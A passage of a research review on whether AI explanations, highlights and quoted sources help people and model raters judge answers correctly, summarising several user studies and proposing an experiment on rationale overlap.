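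The result is especially relevant to overlap because Carton, Mei and Resnick chose this model partly for how well its highlights had matched human annotations in earlier work. They also tried highlighting only the most toxic phrase in each comment, or only words from a fixed list of toxic vocabulary, regardless of context. People did about equally well with all three versions. However, the model classified about half of the comments as non-toxic, and these had little or nothing highlighted in any version, so the comparison wasn't very sensitive.

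The highlights did change which mistakes people made. Among people who didn't see the model's prediction, highlights raised the share of toxic comments judged non-toxic from 27.6% to 35.3% and lowered the share of non-toxic comments judged toxic from 17.9% to 13.3%. Carton, Mei and Resnick suggest that people concentrated on the highlighted words and overlooked toxic language elsewhere.

People who saw both the prediction and the highlights tended to agree less with predictions that a comment was toxic and more with predictions that it wasn't. This may be because people can dispute evidence more easily than they can notice that it's missing. A moderator can decide that a highlighted swear word is harmless, as in the barbecue example. But if the model misses an insult, it highlights nothing, so the moderator has no particular reason to look again.

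Highlights saved time here too. People took 11.9 seconds per comment with the prediction alone and 10.0 seconds with the prediction and highlights, which was about as long as they took with no help.

### Explanations in the model's own words

*BiasX* (2023) tested free-text explanations with 454 people who acted as content moderators for 30 posts. Ten of the posts contained subtle prejudice that an automatic classifier had missed. The explanations covered either the group a post targeted and the stereotype it implied, or why a harmless post was harmless.

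On the ten subtly prejudiced posts, explanations written by experts raised people's accuracy by 7.2 percentage points, compared with 2.4 points for explanations written by GPT-3.5. The smaller gain is doubtful because the paper also reports accuracies on these posts of 64.1% with the experts' explanations and 56.4% with GPT-3.5's. If the experts' explanations added 7.2 points, people who saw no explanation must have scored about 57%, which would mean GPT-3.5's explanations didn't help. The two sets of figures may come from different scoring methods.

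Only 60% of GPT-3.5's explanations for these posts were correct. One described a prejudiced post as harmless. Of the people who saw that explanation, 39.8% judged the post correctly, compared with 55.4% of those who saw no explanation. For another post, which implied a stereotype about transgender people, GPT-3.5's explanation raised accuracy by 20.5 points, slightly more than the experts' did.

The task differs from verification because people didn't judge a separate answer from the model. The explanation more or less gave the answer away, so people could have scored well just by agreeing with the experts. Many evidently didn't agree, since people misjudged more than a third of the subtly prejudiced posts even when shown a correct explanation.

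In ordinary use, a model generates arguments for whichever answer it has chosen. Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2025), in *Arguments that Alter Minds*, tested how such arguments affect people's judgement. They had GPT-4o write arguments for and against both the right answer and a wrong answer to 100 commonsense questions from Social IQA and CommonsenseQA. One question was where a person without a car might listen to talk radio in private. The argument for "bedroom" was that it is quiet and private, and the argument against it was that many people share their bedrooms.

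People rated how plausible each answer was, from 1 (impossible) to 5 (very likely). The table gives the average ratings for the right answer and then for the wrong one.

| Argument shown | Social IQA | CommonsenseQA |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.11, 2.34 | 4.35, 2.41 |
| For the answer | 3.84, 2.81 | 3.91, 2.86 |
| Against the answer | 2.72, 1.85 | 3.28, 1.96 |
| Both | 3.36, 2.39 | 3.70, 2.24 |

An argument for a wrong answer made it seem more plausible, but an argument for a right answer made it seem less plausible. Palta and colleagues suggest that when someone argues that an obvious answer is plausible, people infer that it is no more than plausible. The two effects shrank the difference in plausibility between right and wrong answers by more than 40% on both sets of questions, and showing the arguments on both sides didn't restore it.

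People still rated the right answers higher on average, and they were rating plausibility rather than deciding whether to accept an answer. The ratings without arguments also came from an earlier study with different participants. But people can judge these everyday questions well without help, and the arguments made them worse at it. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) assesses usefulness to people separately from plausibility and faithfulness, which seems sensible if an explanation can make an answer more plausible while making people worse at judging it.

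*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Smyth and colleagues, 2025) found that people overestimated how often a language model was right when they read its ordinary explanations. Longer explanations made them more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. When the researchers adjusted the explanations to reflect the model's own confidence, people estimated its accuracy more realistically and got better at telling right answers from wrong ones. An explanation can therefore help people by signalling the model's doubt, even if it doesn't give them a way to check the answer.

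### Explanations compared with sources

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, compared explanations and source links. They gave 308 people eight factual questions each, such as whether more than two-thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil, along with answers, half of which were wrong. Each answer came alone, with a roughly paragraph-long explanation, with links to three web pages, or with both the explanation and the links.

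| Display | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Links to sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation and links | 79.9% | 76.9% |

When people saw only the answer, they accepted more wrong answers than right ones. Kim and colleagues had deliberately chosen questions that most people got wrong in a pilot study, so the wrong answers seemed more likely to be right.

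Explanations made people more likely to accept both right and wrong answers. Links to sources made people more likely to accept right answers and less likely to accept wrong ones, as a good rationale should. Adding an explanation to the links undid most of their effect on wrong answers.

Some explanations of wrong answers contradicted themselves. In one, the answer to the question about Brazil was "yes", but the populations given were 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for South America, which makes Brazil's share about half. People still accepted 70% of the wrong answers that came with contradictory explanations, compared with 83% of those with consistent ones. The comparison rests on only three questions, which may have been easier for other reasons.

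Most participants (189 of 308) never clicked on a source link, and people opened at least one source in only about a quarter of the cases where links were available. People accepted wrong answers 63% of the time when they had opened a source and 76% of the time when they hadn't. Part of this difference may be because people who already doubted an answer had more reason to open a source. But even 63% is high, given that the web pages were generally accurate.

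People are much more likely to look at evidence when it is on the same screen. In the fact-checking experiment *Show me the evidence*, 208 people could open two documents on the same screen as the claim, and 64% opened both for every claim. They had up to five minutes to decide whether to use the system's verdict or do more research. One group saw an explanation of the verdict, another saw why the system was uncertain, and a third saw neither.

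| Explanation | Right verdicts used | Wrong verdicts used | Opened every document |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.8% | 35.5% | 83% |
| Explanation of the verdict | 76.1% | 39.5% | 57% |
| Explanation of the uncertainty | 71.4% | 32.1% | 55% |

The explanations did not significantly change how often people used right or wrong verdicts. People who had an explanation opened fewer documents, so the explanations replaced some of the reading.

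*Show me the evidence* presents this as encouraging, because people who had the documents didn't rely more on wrong verdicts when they also read an explanation. The documents may well be the reason, but every group had them, so the experiment can't show how many wrong verdicts people would have used without any evidence. Caution was also easy, because participants could choose "do more research" without penalty, whereas in a real job it would mean more work. The experiment used only eight claims, so the results could depend a good deal on which four the system got wrong.

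### Why the results differ

These experiments used different tasks, so their acceptance rates aren't directly comparable. It is fairer to compare how much each display changed people's behaviour, in percentage points, relative to people in the same experiment who didn't see it.

| Display added | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Highlighted sentence (Lamm and colleagues) | +2 | −3 |
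| Highlighted sentence and linked phrases (Lamm and colleagues) | 0 | −5 |
| Spoken sentence (González and colleagues) | +9 | −6 |
| Links to sources (Kim and colleagues) | +6 | −10 |
| Explanation (Kim and colleagues) | +11 | +5 |
| Explanation of the verdict (*Show me the evidence*) | +3 | +4 |
| Highlights in reasoning (Nguyen, Bolton and colleagues) | +6 | +17 |

The displays that helped most with both right and wrong answers, the spoken sentence and the links, gave people information they didn't already have. González and colleagues suggest that this is why explanations worked in their experiment after failing in several others. A highlight in a film review or a comment points to words that people can read anyway, while a quotation from Wikipedia may tell them something new. If this is right, quotations should help most when people can't see the full document or don't have time to read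 it, but then they also can't find out what the model left out.

It also matters whether the quotation is enough to settle the question, as Fok and Weld's theory of verification would predict. One sentence can confirm the answer to many of the questions in *QED*, but in an arithmetic problem, people still have to do the calculation after reading the highlighted facts. Carton, Mei and Resnick explain their own result in a similar way. They say the hard part was predicting how other people would react to the offensive words, and finding those words didn't help with that. Even a sufficient quotation doesn't always help, since the sentence about the National League settles the question and still misled many people.

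None of the experiments tested time pressure by varying how long people had. The two-minute limit may have contributed to the poor results for highlighted reasoning, although people took less than a minute on average. The closest thing to a test is González and colleagues' comparison of speech and text. People who read a paragraph on a screen judged 77.6% of answers correctly, while people who heard the same paragraph judged 70.4% correctly. Almost two-thirds of the listeners thought the paragraph was too long, while more than 85% of the readers thought it was the right length. Listeners did better with a single sentence because they can't skim or go back. A doctor or moderator in a hurry might also do better with a shorter quotation, even if it has lower recall because it leaves out some of the gold evidence.

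People also have to decide whether to trust the source. This hardly arises when the task is to judge an answer by a given passage, as it was for the raters in *Honest Students from Untrusted Teachers*. In *Show me the evidence*, the researchers hid the names of the sources and told participants to treat every source as reasonably reliable. Some participants said they found it hard to trust the documents without knowing where they came from, and some took statistics as a sign of quality. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, some people who saw links said that having sources at all made an answer more credible. A citation that nobody opens could therefore make a wrong answer more convincing, though on average the links in that experiment made wrong answers less convincing.

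Wrong answers were also far more common in these experiments than they usually are in practice. In most experiments, about half of the answers were wrong, which gave people plenty of reason to be suspicious. If a model is right 95% of the time, an average of 19 out of every 20 quotations a person checks will support a right answer, and the person may read the next one less carefully. People who knew that half of the answers were wrong still accepted most of them, so they probably wouldn't be more vigilant when errors are rare.

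## Measuring verification directly

Researchers can measure verification without gold rationales by checking whether people judge answers more accurately when they see a rationale. Zhu and colleagues propose a score for this called balanced verifiability. They apply it to free-text explanations, but it would work equally well for quotations.

### Balanced verifiability

The score requires two judgements of each answer. First, a rater, either a person or a language model, judges whether the answer is correct from the question and answer alone. Then the same rater or another one judges the answer with its explanation. Zhu and colleagues sort the answers into four groups, according to whether the answer is right and whether the first judgement was right. They calculate the accuracy of the second judgements in each group and average the four results.

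| Answer | Judgement without the explanation | Correct judgement with it | Accuracy with it (invented) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Accepted | Reject after all | 0.40 |
| Wrong | Rejected | Still reject | 0.80 |
| Right | Rejected | Accept after all | 0.70 |
| Right | Accepted | Still accept | 0.95 |

Balanced verifiability = (0.40 + 0.80 + 0.70 + 0.95) / 4 = 0.71

A rater who accepts everything scores 0, 0, 1 and 1 in the four groups, which averages 0.5 even if the model is right 90% of the time. A rater who rejects everything also averages 0.5, as does one who ignores the explanation and repeats their first judgement, however accurate that judgement was.

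A score above 0.5 doesn't prove that the explanations helped. Suppose raters are right 80% of the time with or without explanations, but make their mistakes on different answers each time. They will be right about 80% of the time in every group, so useless explanations will score 0.80. Researchers could measure this effect by having raters judge the same answers twice without explanations. Until they do, differences between scores are more informative than the scores themselves.

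### Students, models and rewritten explanations

Zhu and colleagues tested 19 university students on 40 competition-level mathematics problems, half of which a model had answered wrongly. Each student judged eight answers with explanations and eight without. They judged 127 of 152 answers correctly without explanations (83.6%) and 123 of 152 with them (80.9%), so the explanations may have made no difference.

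The students were also unusually good at the task. To take part, they had to pass a test that involved judging a model's solutions and finding the errors in them. Zhu and colleagues report the students' accuracy only for right and wrong answers combined, so the explanations could have helped the students judge one kind of answer and made them worse at judging the other.

For the rest of the paper, three small language models replaced the students as raters. They judged answers from seven models on five sets of questions. More accurate models often had lower balanced verifiability. The table shows the results for GSM8K, the set of school mathematics problems.

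| Model | Accuracy | Balanced verifiability | Wrong answers caught (accepted at first, rejected at first) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 75.4% | 0.76 | 47%, 72% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 77.9% | 0.80 | 60%, 76% |
| Tulu 3.1 8B | 88.2% | 0.79 | 51%, 77% |
| Grok 4 | 92.7% | 0.63 | 7%, 50% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 95.9% | 0.57 | 7%, 26% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 97.2% | 0.64 | 22%, 43% |
| Qwen3 8B | 97.8% | 0.65 | 16%, 36% |

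Raters accepted nearly all the right answers from every model, so the differences between models come almost entirely from how raters judged wrong answers. When DeepSeek-V3 was wrong, raters who saw its explanation usually accepted the answer, even if they had rejected it at first.

Llama 4 Maverick was an exception to this pattern on a harder set of mathematics problems, where it was right 90% of the time and had the highest balanced verifiability of all seven models, at 0.83. The scores for the most accurate models also depend on very few mistakes. With 200 questions in each set, a model that is right 98% of the time gives about four wrong answers, and those determine half of its score. Scores also vary between analyses of the same model, as the paper reports 0.76, 0.79 and 0.84 for Tulu 3.1 on GSM8K.

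Zhu and colleagues suggest that training a model on human preferences makes all its explanations more fluent, including those for wrong answers. After Tulu had this training, raters caught 60% of the wrong answers they had at first accepted, down from 72%. But Tulu's accuracy also rose from 66% to 82%, so the remaining errors were probably on harder questions, and raters might have missed more of them even if the explanations were no more persuasive. Grouping answers by the raters' first judgement controls for difficulty only roughly.

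Zhu and colleagues also tried rewriting explanations without changing the answers. Making them more formal, more concise or easier to follow step by step gave mixed results, and on GSM8K it lowered the score for every model they tried. Two methods did help, both by adding information that the original explanation lacked:

- For mathematics, a model compares the explanation with other responses to the same question and rewrites it to point out possible errors. This raised balanced verifiability by 0.02 to 0.08.
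- For factual questions, a stronger model checks each claim in the explanation. The rewritten version has a visible note beside any claim that is wrong or that the stronger model couldn't verify. This raised balanced verifiability by 0.03 to 0.09.

With both methods, raters are partly reading another model's opinion of the answer rather than evidence they can check for themselves. That opinion may be useful, but a simple warning that another model disagreed might have worked just as well. For quoted evidence, a comparable method would have a second model search the document for passages that count against the answer.

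In the study by Zhu and colleagues, hedging only the explanations that the model was least confident about had little effect, and hedging all of them usually worked about as well. But in the experiment by Steyvers and colleagues, people got better at telling right answers from wrong ones when explanations reflected the model's confidence. The results may differ because Zhu and colleagues used small models whose confidence was a poor guide to whether they were right.

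### Language models in place of readers

Nearly all of these results depend on whether a language model is a good substitute for a human reader. Zhu and colleagues found that their model raters agreed with the students at a Cohen's kappa of 0.50 when both saw explanations. They call this high agreement, but most of it could be because models and students were both usually right.

The models were right 84.8% of the time and the students 80.9%. If their mistakes were unrelated, they would both be right on 68.6% of answers and both be wrong on 2.9%, so they would agree on 71.5%. If chance agreement is about 50%, as it would be for raters who accept half of the answers, kappa is:

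(0.715 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.43

The same calculation for answers without explanations gives 0.47, and the actual figure was 0.48. Models and students may therefore have accepted largely different wrong answers. Two students might not have agreed with each other much better, but a model can't substitute for readers unless it predicts which wrong answers will fool them.

Zhu and colleagues also report that explanations raised the models' accuracy from 55% to 85%. However, they had chosen the 40 answers so that half were ones a model had misjudged without an explanation or any reasoning, and this selection lowered the accuracy without explanations. When the models reasoned step by step before judging, they reached 85% without explanations.

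A capable model can often judge an answer by solving the problem itself. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) had models predict which labels a text classifier would choose. The classifier had mislabelled half of the texts. On several datasets, models given only the task description and category names predicted more than 70% of the labels correctly. Explanations of the classifier usually improved predictions little, even when some were clearly more informative than others. For biographies of dentists, physicians and surgeons, one method linked "dentist" to words like "teeth" and another only contrasted it with words like "professor", but both methods had the same average score.

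Poché and colleagues recommend including extra cases where the classifier is wrong, because a model can't predict the classifier's answers in those cases just by working out the correct label. They also found clearer benefits from explanations on a task with easily confused categories, such as anger and annoyance.

The effect of an explanation also depends heavily on which model judges the answer. Tu, Ni and Bi (2026), in *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality*, asked ten models to judge answers with and without the reasoning that led to them. The table shows results for factual questions answered by Qwen3 8B, which was right 23% of the time. The percentages are calculated from the paper's figures, which are shares of all answers.

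| Rater | Right answers accepted (without reasoning, with it) | Wrong answers accepted (without reasoning, with it) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 84%, 96% | 50%, 86% |
| GPT-4o | 89%, 83% | 30%, 29% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 91%, 75% | 45%, 23% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 91%, 56% | 29%, 8% |

With the reasoning, Qwen3 accepted many more answers and Claude accepted many fewer. Claude's accuracy rose from 76% to 84%, but mainly because most of the answers were wrong and it rejected more of both right and wrong answers. The difference between its acceptance rates for right and wrong answers fell from 62 to 48 percentage points. Of these four raters, only DeepSeek-V3.1 got better at telling right answers from wrong ones by that measure.

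Tu and colleagues also started the reasoning with four true but irrelevant statements, such as how long the Earth takes to orbit the Sun. GPT-4o then accepted 18% of the answers, down from 49%. People might find such statements odd, but it isn't obvious that they would react as strongly.

Models can also be more lenient than people. In *From Program Slices to Causal Clarity* (2026), 12 people and three models assessed explanations of software failures. The models gave passing marks more often, especially for brevity, but largely agreed with people on whether an explanation identified the cause and suggested a useful fix.

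### An audit of corrupted explanations

In *What Do Rationales Communicate?*, Zhang and Wu (2026) tested whether a DeepSeek model responds to false statements in an explanation. They asked it whether an answer was supported, changing only the explanation and keeping the question, evidence and answer the same. Rewording the explanation without changing its meaning changed the model's judgement in 1 to 4% of cases. Inserting a false statement, such as that Fiorello La Guardia was mayor of Chicago instead of New York, changed it in 34 to 55% of cases. When the instructions didn't tell the model to check the explanation, false statements changed only 10 to 22% of its judgements.

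To compare the model with people, Zhang and Wu selected 50 cases by type of explanation and, for corrupted explanations, by how the model had responded. An annotator then judged each case without knowing the model's decision.

| How Zhang and Wu chose the cases | Cases | Annotator agreed with the model |
|---|---|---|
| Corrupted explanation, model switched to rejecting | 20 | 19 |
| Corrupted explanation, model still accepted | 10 | 1 |
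| Original explanation | 10 | 9 |
| Reworded explanation | 10 | 8 |

In nine of the ten cases where the model had accepted a corrupted explanation, the annotator rejected the output or marked it unclear. Zhang and Wu chose those ten cases because the model had accepted them, so this result doesn't show how often the model accepts corrupted explanations. If people reject nearly all corrupted explanations, they will reject about nine in ten of these cases whether the model accepts such explanations often or rarely. The overall agreement (74%, with a kappa of 0.52) also depends on how many cases of each kind Zhang and Wu included, and they warn against using the audit to estimate the model's general accuracy.

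Another of their audits gives a better idea of how often the model accepts corrupted explanations. It covered 48 of them, balanced by type of corruption and number of reasoning steps. The model accepted 16 (38%) of the 42 that were properly corrupted.

The annotator was also judging whether the whole output was supported, including the explanation. In one case, the corrupted explanation placed a company's headquarters in New York City instead of Santa Monica, but the answer was still correct. Although the model missed the false statement, accepting the answer was right for someone who only wanted to know whether it was correct. The audit therefore shows that a model can miss errors that a person notices in an explanation, but not how many more wrong answers the model would accept.

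### How much a rationale improves a decision

Balanced verifiability gives equal weight to all four groups of answers, regardless of how serious each mistake is. Guo, Ustun and Hullman instead value an explanation by how much it improves a particular decision. They first assign a payoff to each outcome. In one example, a doctor must decide whether to order a biopsy. A biopsy that finds disease is worth 1, an unnecessary one is worth 0, and not ordering one is worth 0.5. The doctor should therefore order a biopsy if disease is more likely than not.

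Changing the payoffs can change whether a rationale is worth showing. In the experiment by Nguyen, Bolton and colleagues, highlights made people accept more right answers and more wrong ones. If a model is right on 900 of 1,000 questions, their acceptance rates imply the following mistakes:

| | Without highlights | With highlights |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers rejected | 191 | 140 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 28 | 45 |
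| Total cost if all mistakes are equally bad | 219 | 185 |
| Total cost if accepting a wrong answer is ten times as bad | 471 | 590 |

The highlights are worth showing if accepting a wrong answer is as bad as rejecting a right one. In a hospital, where accepting a wrong answer might be far worse, the same highlights would do harm.

Once the payoffs are fixed, Guo, Ustun and Hullman calculate three quantities. Suppose a model is right 80% of the time and a reader gets 1 point for each correct judgement:

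- The theoretic value of an explanation is the most that anyone could gain from the information in the case. Accepting everything scores 0.80 on average. If a perfect reader of the document would always be right, the theoretic value is 1.00 − 0.80 = 0.20.
- The human-complementary value is the part of the possible gain that people don't already achieve. If people judge 85% of answers correctly without rationales, and no one could do better by reinterpreting their judgements, it is 1.00 − 0.85 = 0.15.
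- The behavioural value is the improvement when researchers show the explanation to a randomly chosen group of people. If their accuracy rises to 88%, it is 0.03, a fifth of the 0.15 that was available.

Researchers can estimate the first two before showing anyone an explanation. If people already do nearly as well as possible, even an excellent rationale will have little effect, so a disappointing result is weak evidence that the rationale is bad.

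However, the best possible score is hard to estimate for long documents. Every document is different, so a program that calculates the score can memorise which answer goes with which document and appear perfect. Guo, Ustun and Hullman avoid this by grouping similar cases and testing the groups on new data, but the estimate then depends on how well the groups capture what matters. In one of their demonstrations, they used a language model in place of people.

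### The missing experiment

The behavioural value shows whether rationales help, but not whether overlap predicts which ones do. Several experiments have tested people on right and wrong answers with and without evidence, and a few papers have compared overlap with human performance, but none seems to have done both for the same answers. A suitable experiment would have four steps:

1. Choose a dataset in which every answer has gold evidence, such as Evidence Inference, so that an empty gold rationale can't give away the correct label.
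2. Have a model answer the questions and quote its evidence. Score the overlap of each quotation, and select right and wrong answers with a wide range of scores.
3. Give readers the question, the document and the answer, with limited time. For each answer, show the quotation to a random half of the readers.
4. Record whether each reader accepts or rejects the answer.

Every answer in this design has an overlap score, even when the reader doesn't see the quotation. Researchers can therefore check whether overlap predicts how well readers do when they can't see it.

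They would then fit a regression to the judgements of wrong answers, and another to the judgements of right ones:

log-odds of a correct judgement = a + b × shown + c × overlap + d × (shown × overlap) + e × difficulty + f × confidence

Here, "shown" is 1 if the reader saw the quotation and 0 otherwise, and overlap runs from 0 to 1. Difficulty could be the share of readers in a separate group who misjudged the answer when they had only the document. Confidence is the model's own confidence, which readers don't see. The log-odds of a probability p are ln(p / (1 − p)), and a is the log-odds when all the other terms are zero.

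For wrong answers, a correct judgement means rejecting the answer, so the coefficients have these meanings:

| Coefficient | Meaning for wrong answers |
|---|---|
| b | The effect of showing a quotation with no overlap. If it is positive, such quotations help readers catch errors. If it is negative, they make errors harder to catch. |
| c | How overlap relates to catching errors when readers see no quotation. This can't be an effect of the quotation, so it reflects other differences between the questions. |
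| d | How the effect of showing the quotation changes as overlap rises from 0 to 1. |
| e | Whether readers catch fewer errors on harder questions. |
| f | Whether readers catch fewer errors when the model is more confident. |

The most important coefficient is d. For wrong answers, the two common uses of overlap imply opposite signs for it. If low overlap is a warning sign that readers can see, showing a quotation should help them most when its overlap is low, so d should be negative. Developers who rank systems by overlap assume that higher overlap makes a rationale more useful, which implies a positive d. It could be positive if readers notice that a well-chosen quotation contradicts the answer.

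When an answer is right, readers judge it correctly by accepting it, so a positive d would mean that quotations with higher overlap do more to convince them. If d were positive for right answers and negative for wrong ones, overlap would measure how strongly a quotation persuades readers to accept an answer, whether or not the answer is right.

An invented example shows why some readers must not see a quotation. Each percentage is the share of wrong answers that readers catch, with difficulty and confidence held constant.

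| | No overlap (without quotation, with it) | Full overlap (without quotation, with it) | b | c | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low overlap works as a warning | 40%, 60% | 50%, 50% | 0.81 | 0.41 | −0.81 |
| Quotations make no difference | 60%, 60% | 50%, 50% | 0 | −0.41 | 0 |

In both rows, readers who see the quotations catch 60% of the errors with no overlap and 50% of those with full overlap. If everyone saw the quotations, researchers couldn't tell the two situations apart.

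Randomly showing the quotation makes b a fair estimate of its effect, but nobody randomly assigns overlap. If quotations help most with long documents, and long documents also tend to have low overlap, d could be negative even though overlap itself makes no difference. Researchers should therefore also include shown × difficulty and shown × confidence in the regression. Shown × document length would also be worth including. In *To Believe or Not To Believe*, retrieved passages were a good compromise for simple checks, but the whole document may have been better for complex ones.

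The experiment would have to be large. Suppose researchers divide the wrong answers into low and high overlap, show them with and without quotations, and want an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point difference in how much the quotations help. If readers catch about half of the errors, the researchers need roughly 780 judgements in each of the four conditions, or about 3,100 in total. That is 125 readers judging 25 wrong answers each, plus the right answers. They would need more judgements than this because those by the same reader or about the same answer tend to be similar.

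Finding enough wrong answers is also a problem. GPT-4 was wrong on 11% of the Evidence Inference items for which it quoted real text, so 200 wrong answers would require about 1,800 such items. A more accurate model would require more. Model raters could help researchers choose the questions and test the design cheaply, but human readers would still be needed to measure whether people can use the rationales to verify answers.

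Researchers could also randomise overlap by showing all readers the same wrong answer, but giving some the gold passage and others a different passage of similar length. Any difference in how many errors the two groups caught would then be an effect of the passage. The drawback is that a real model would rarely produce some pairings of answer and passage.
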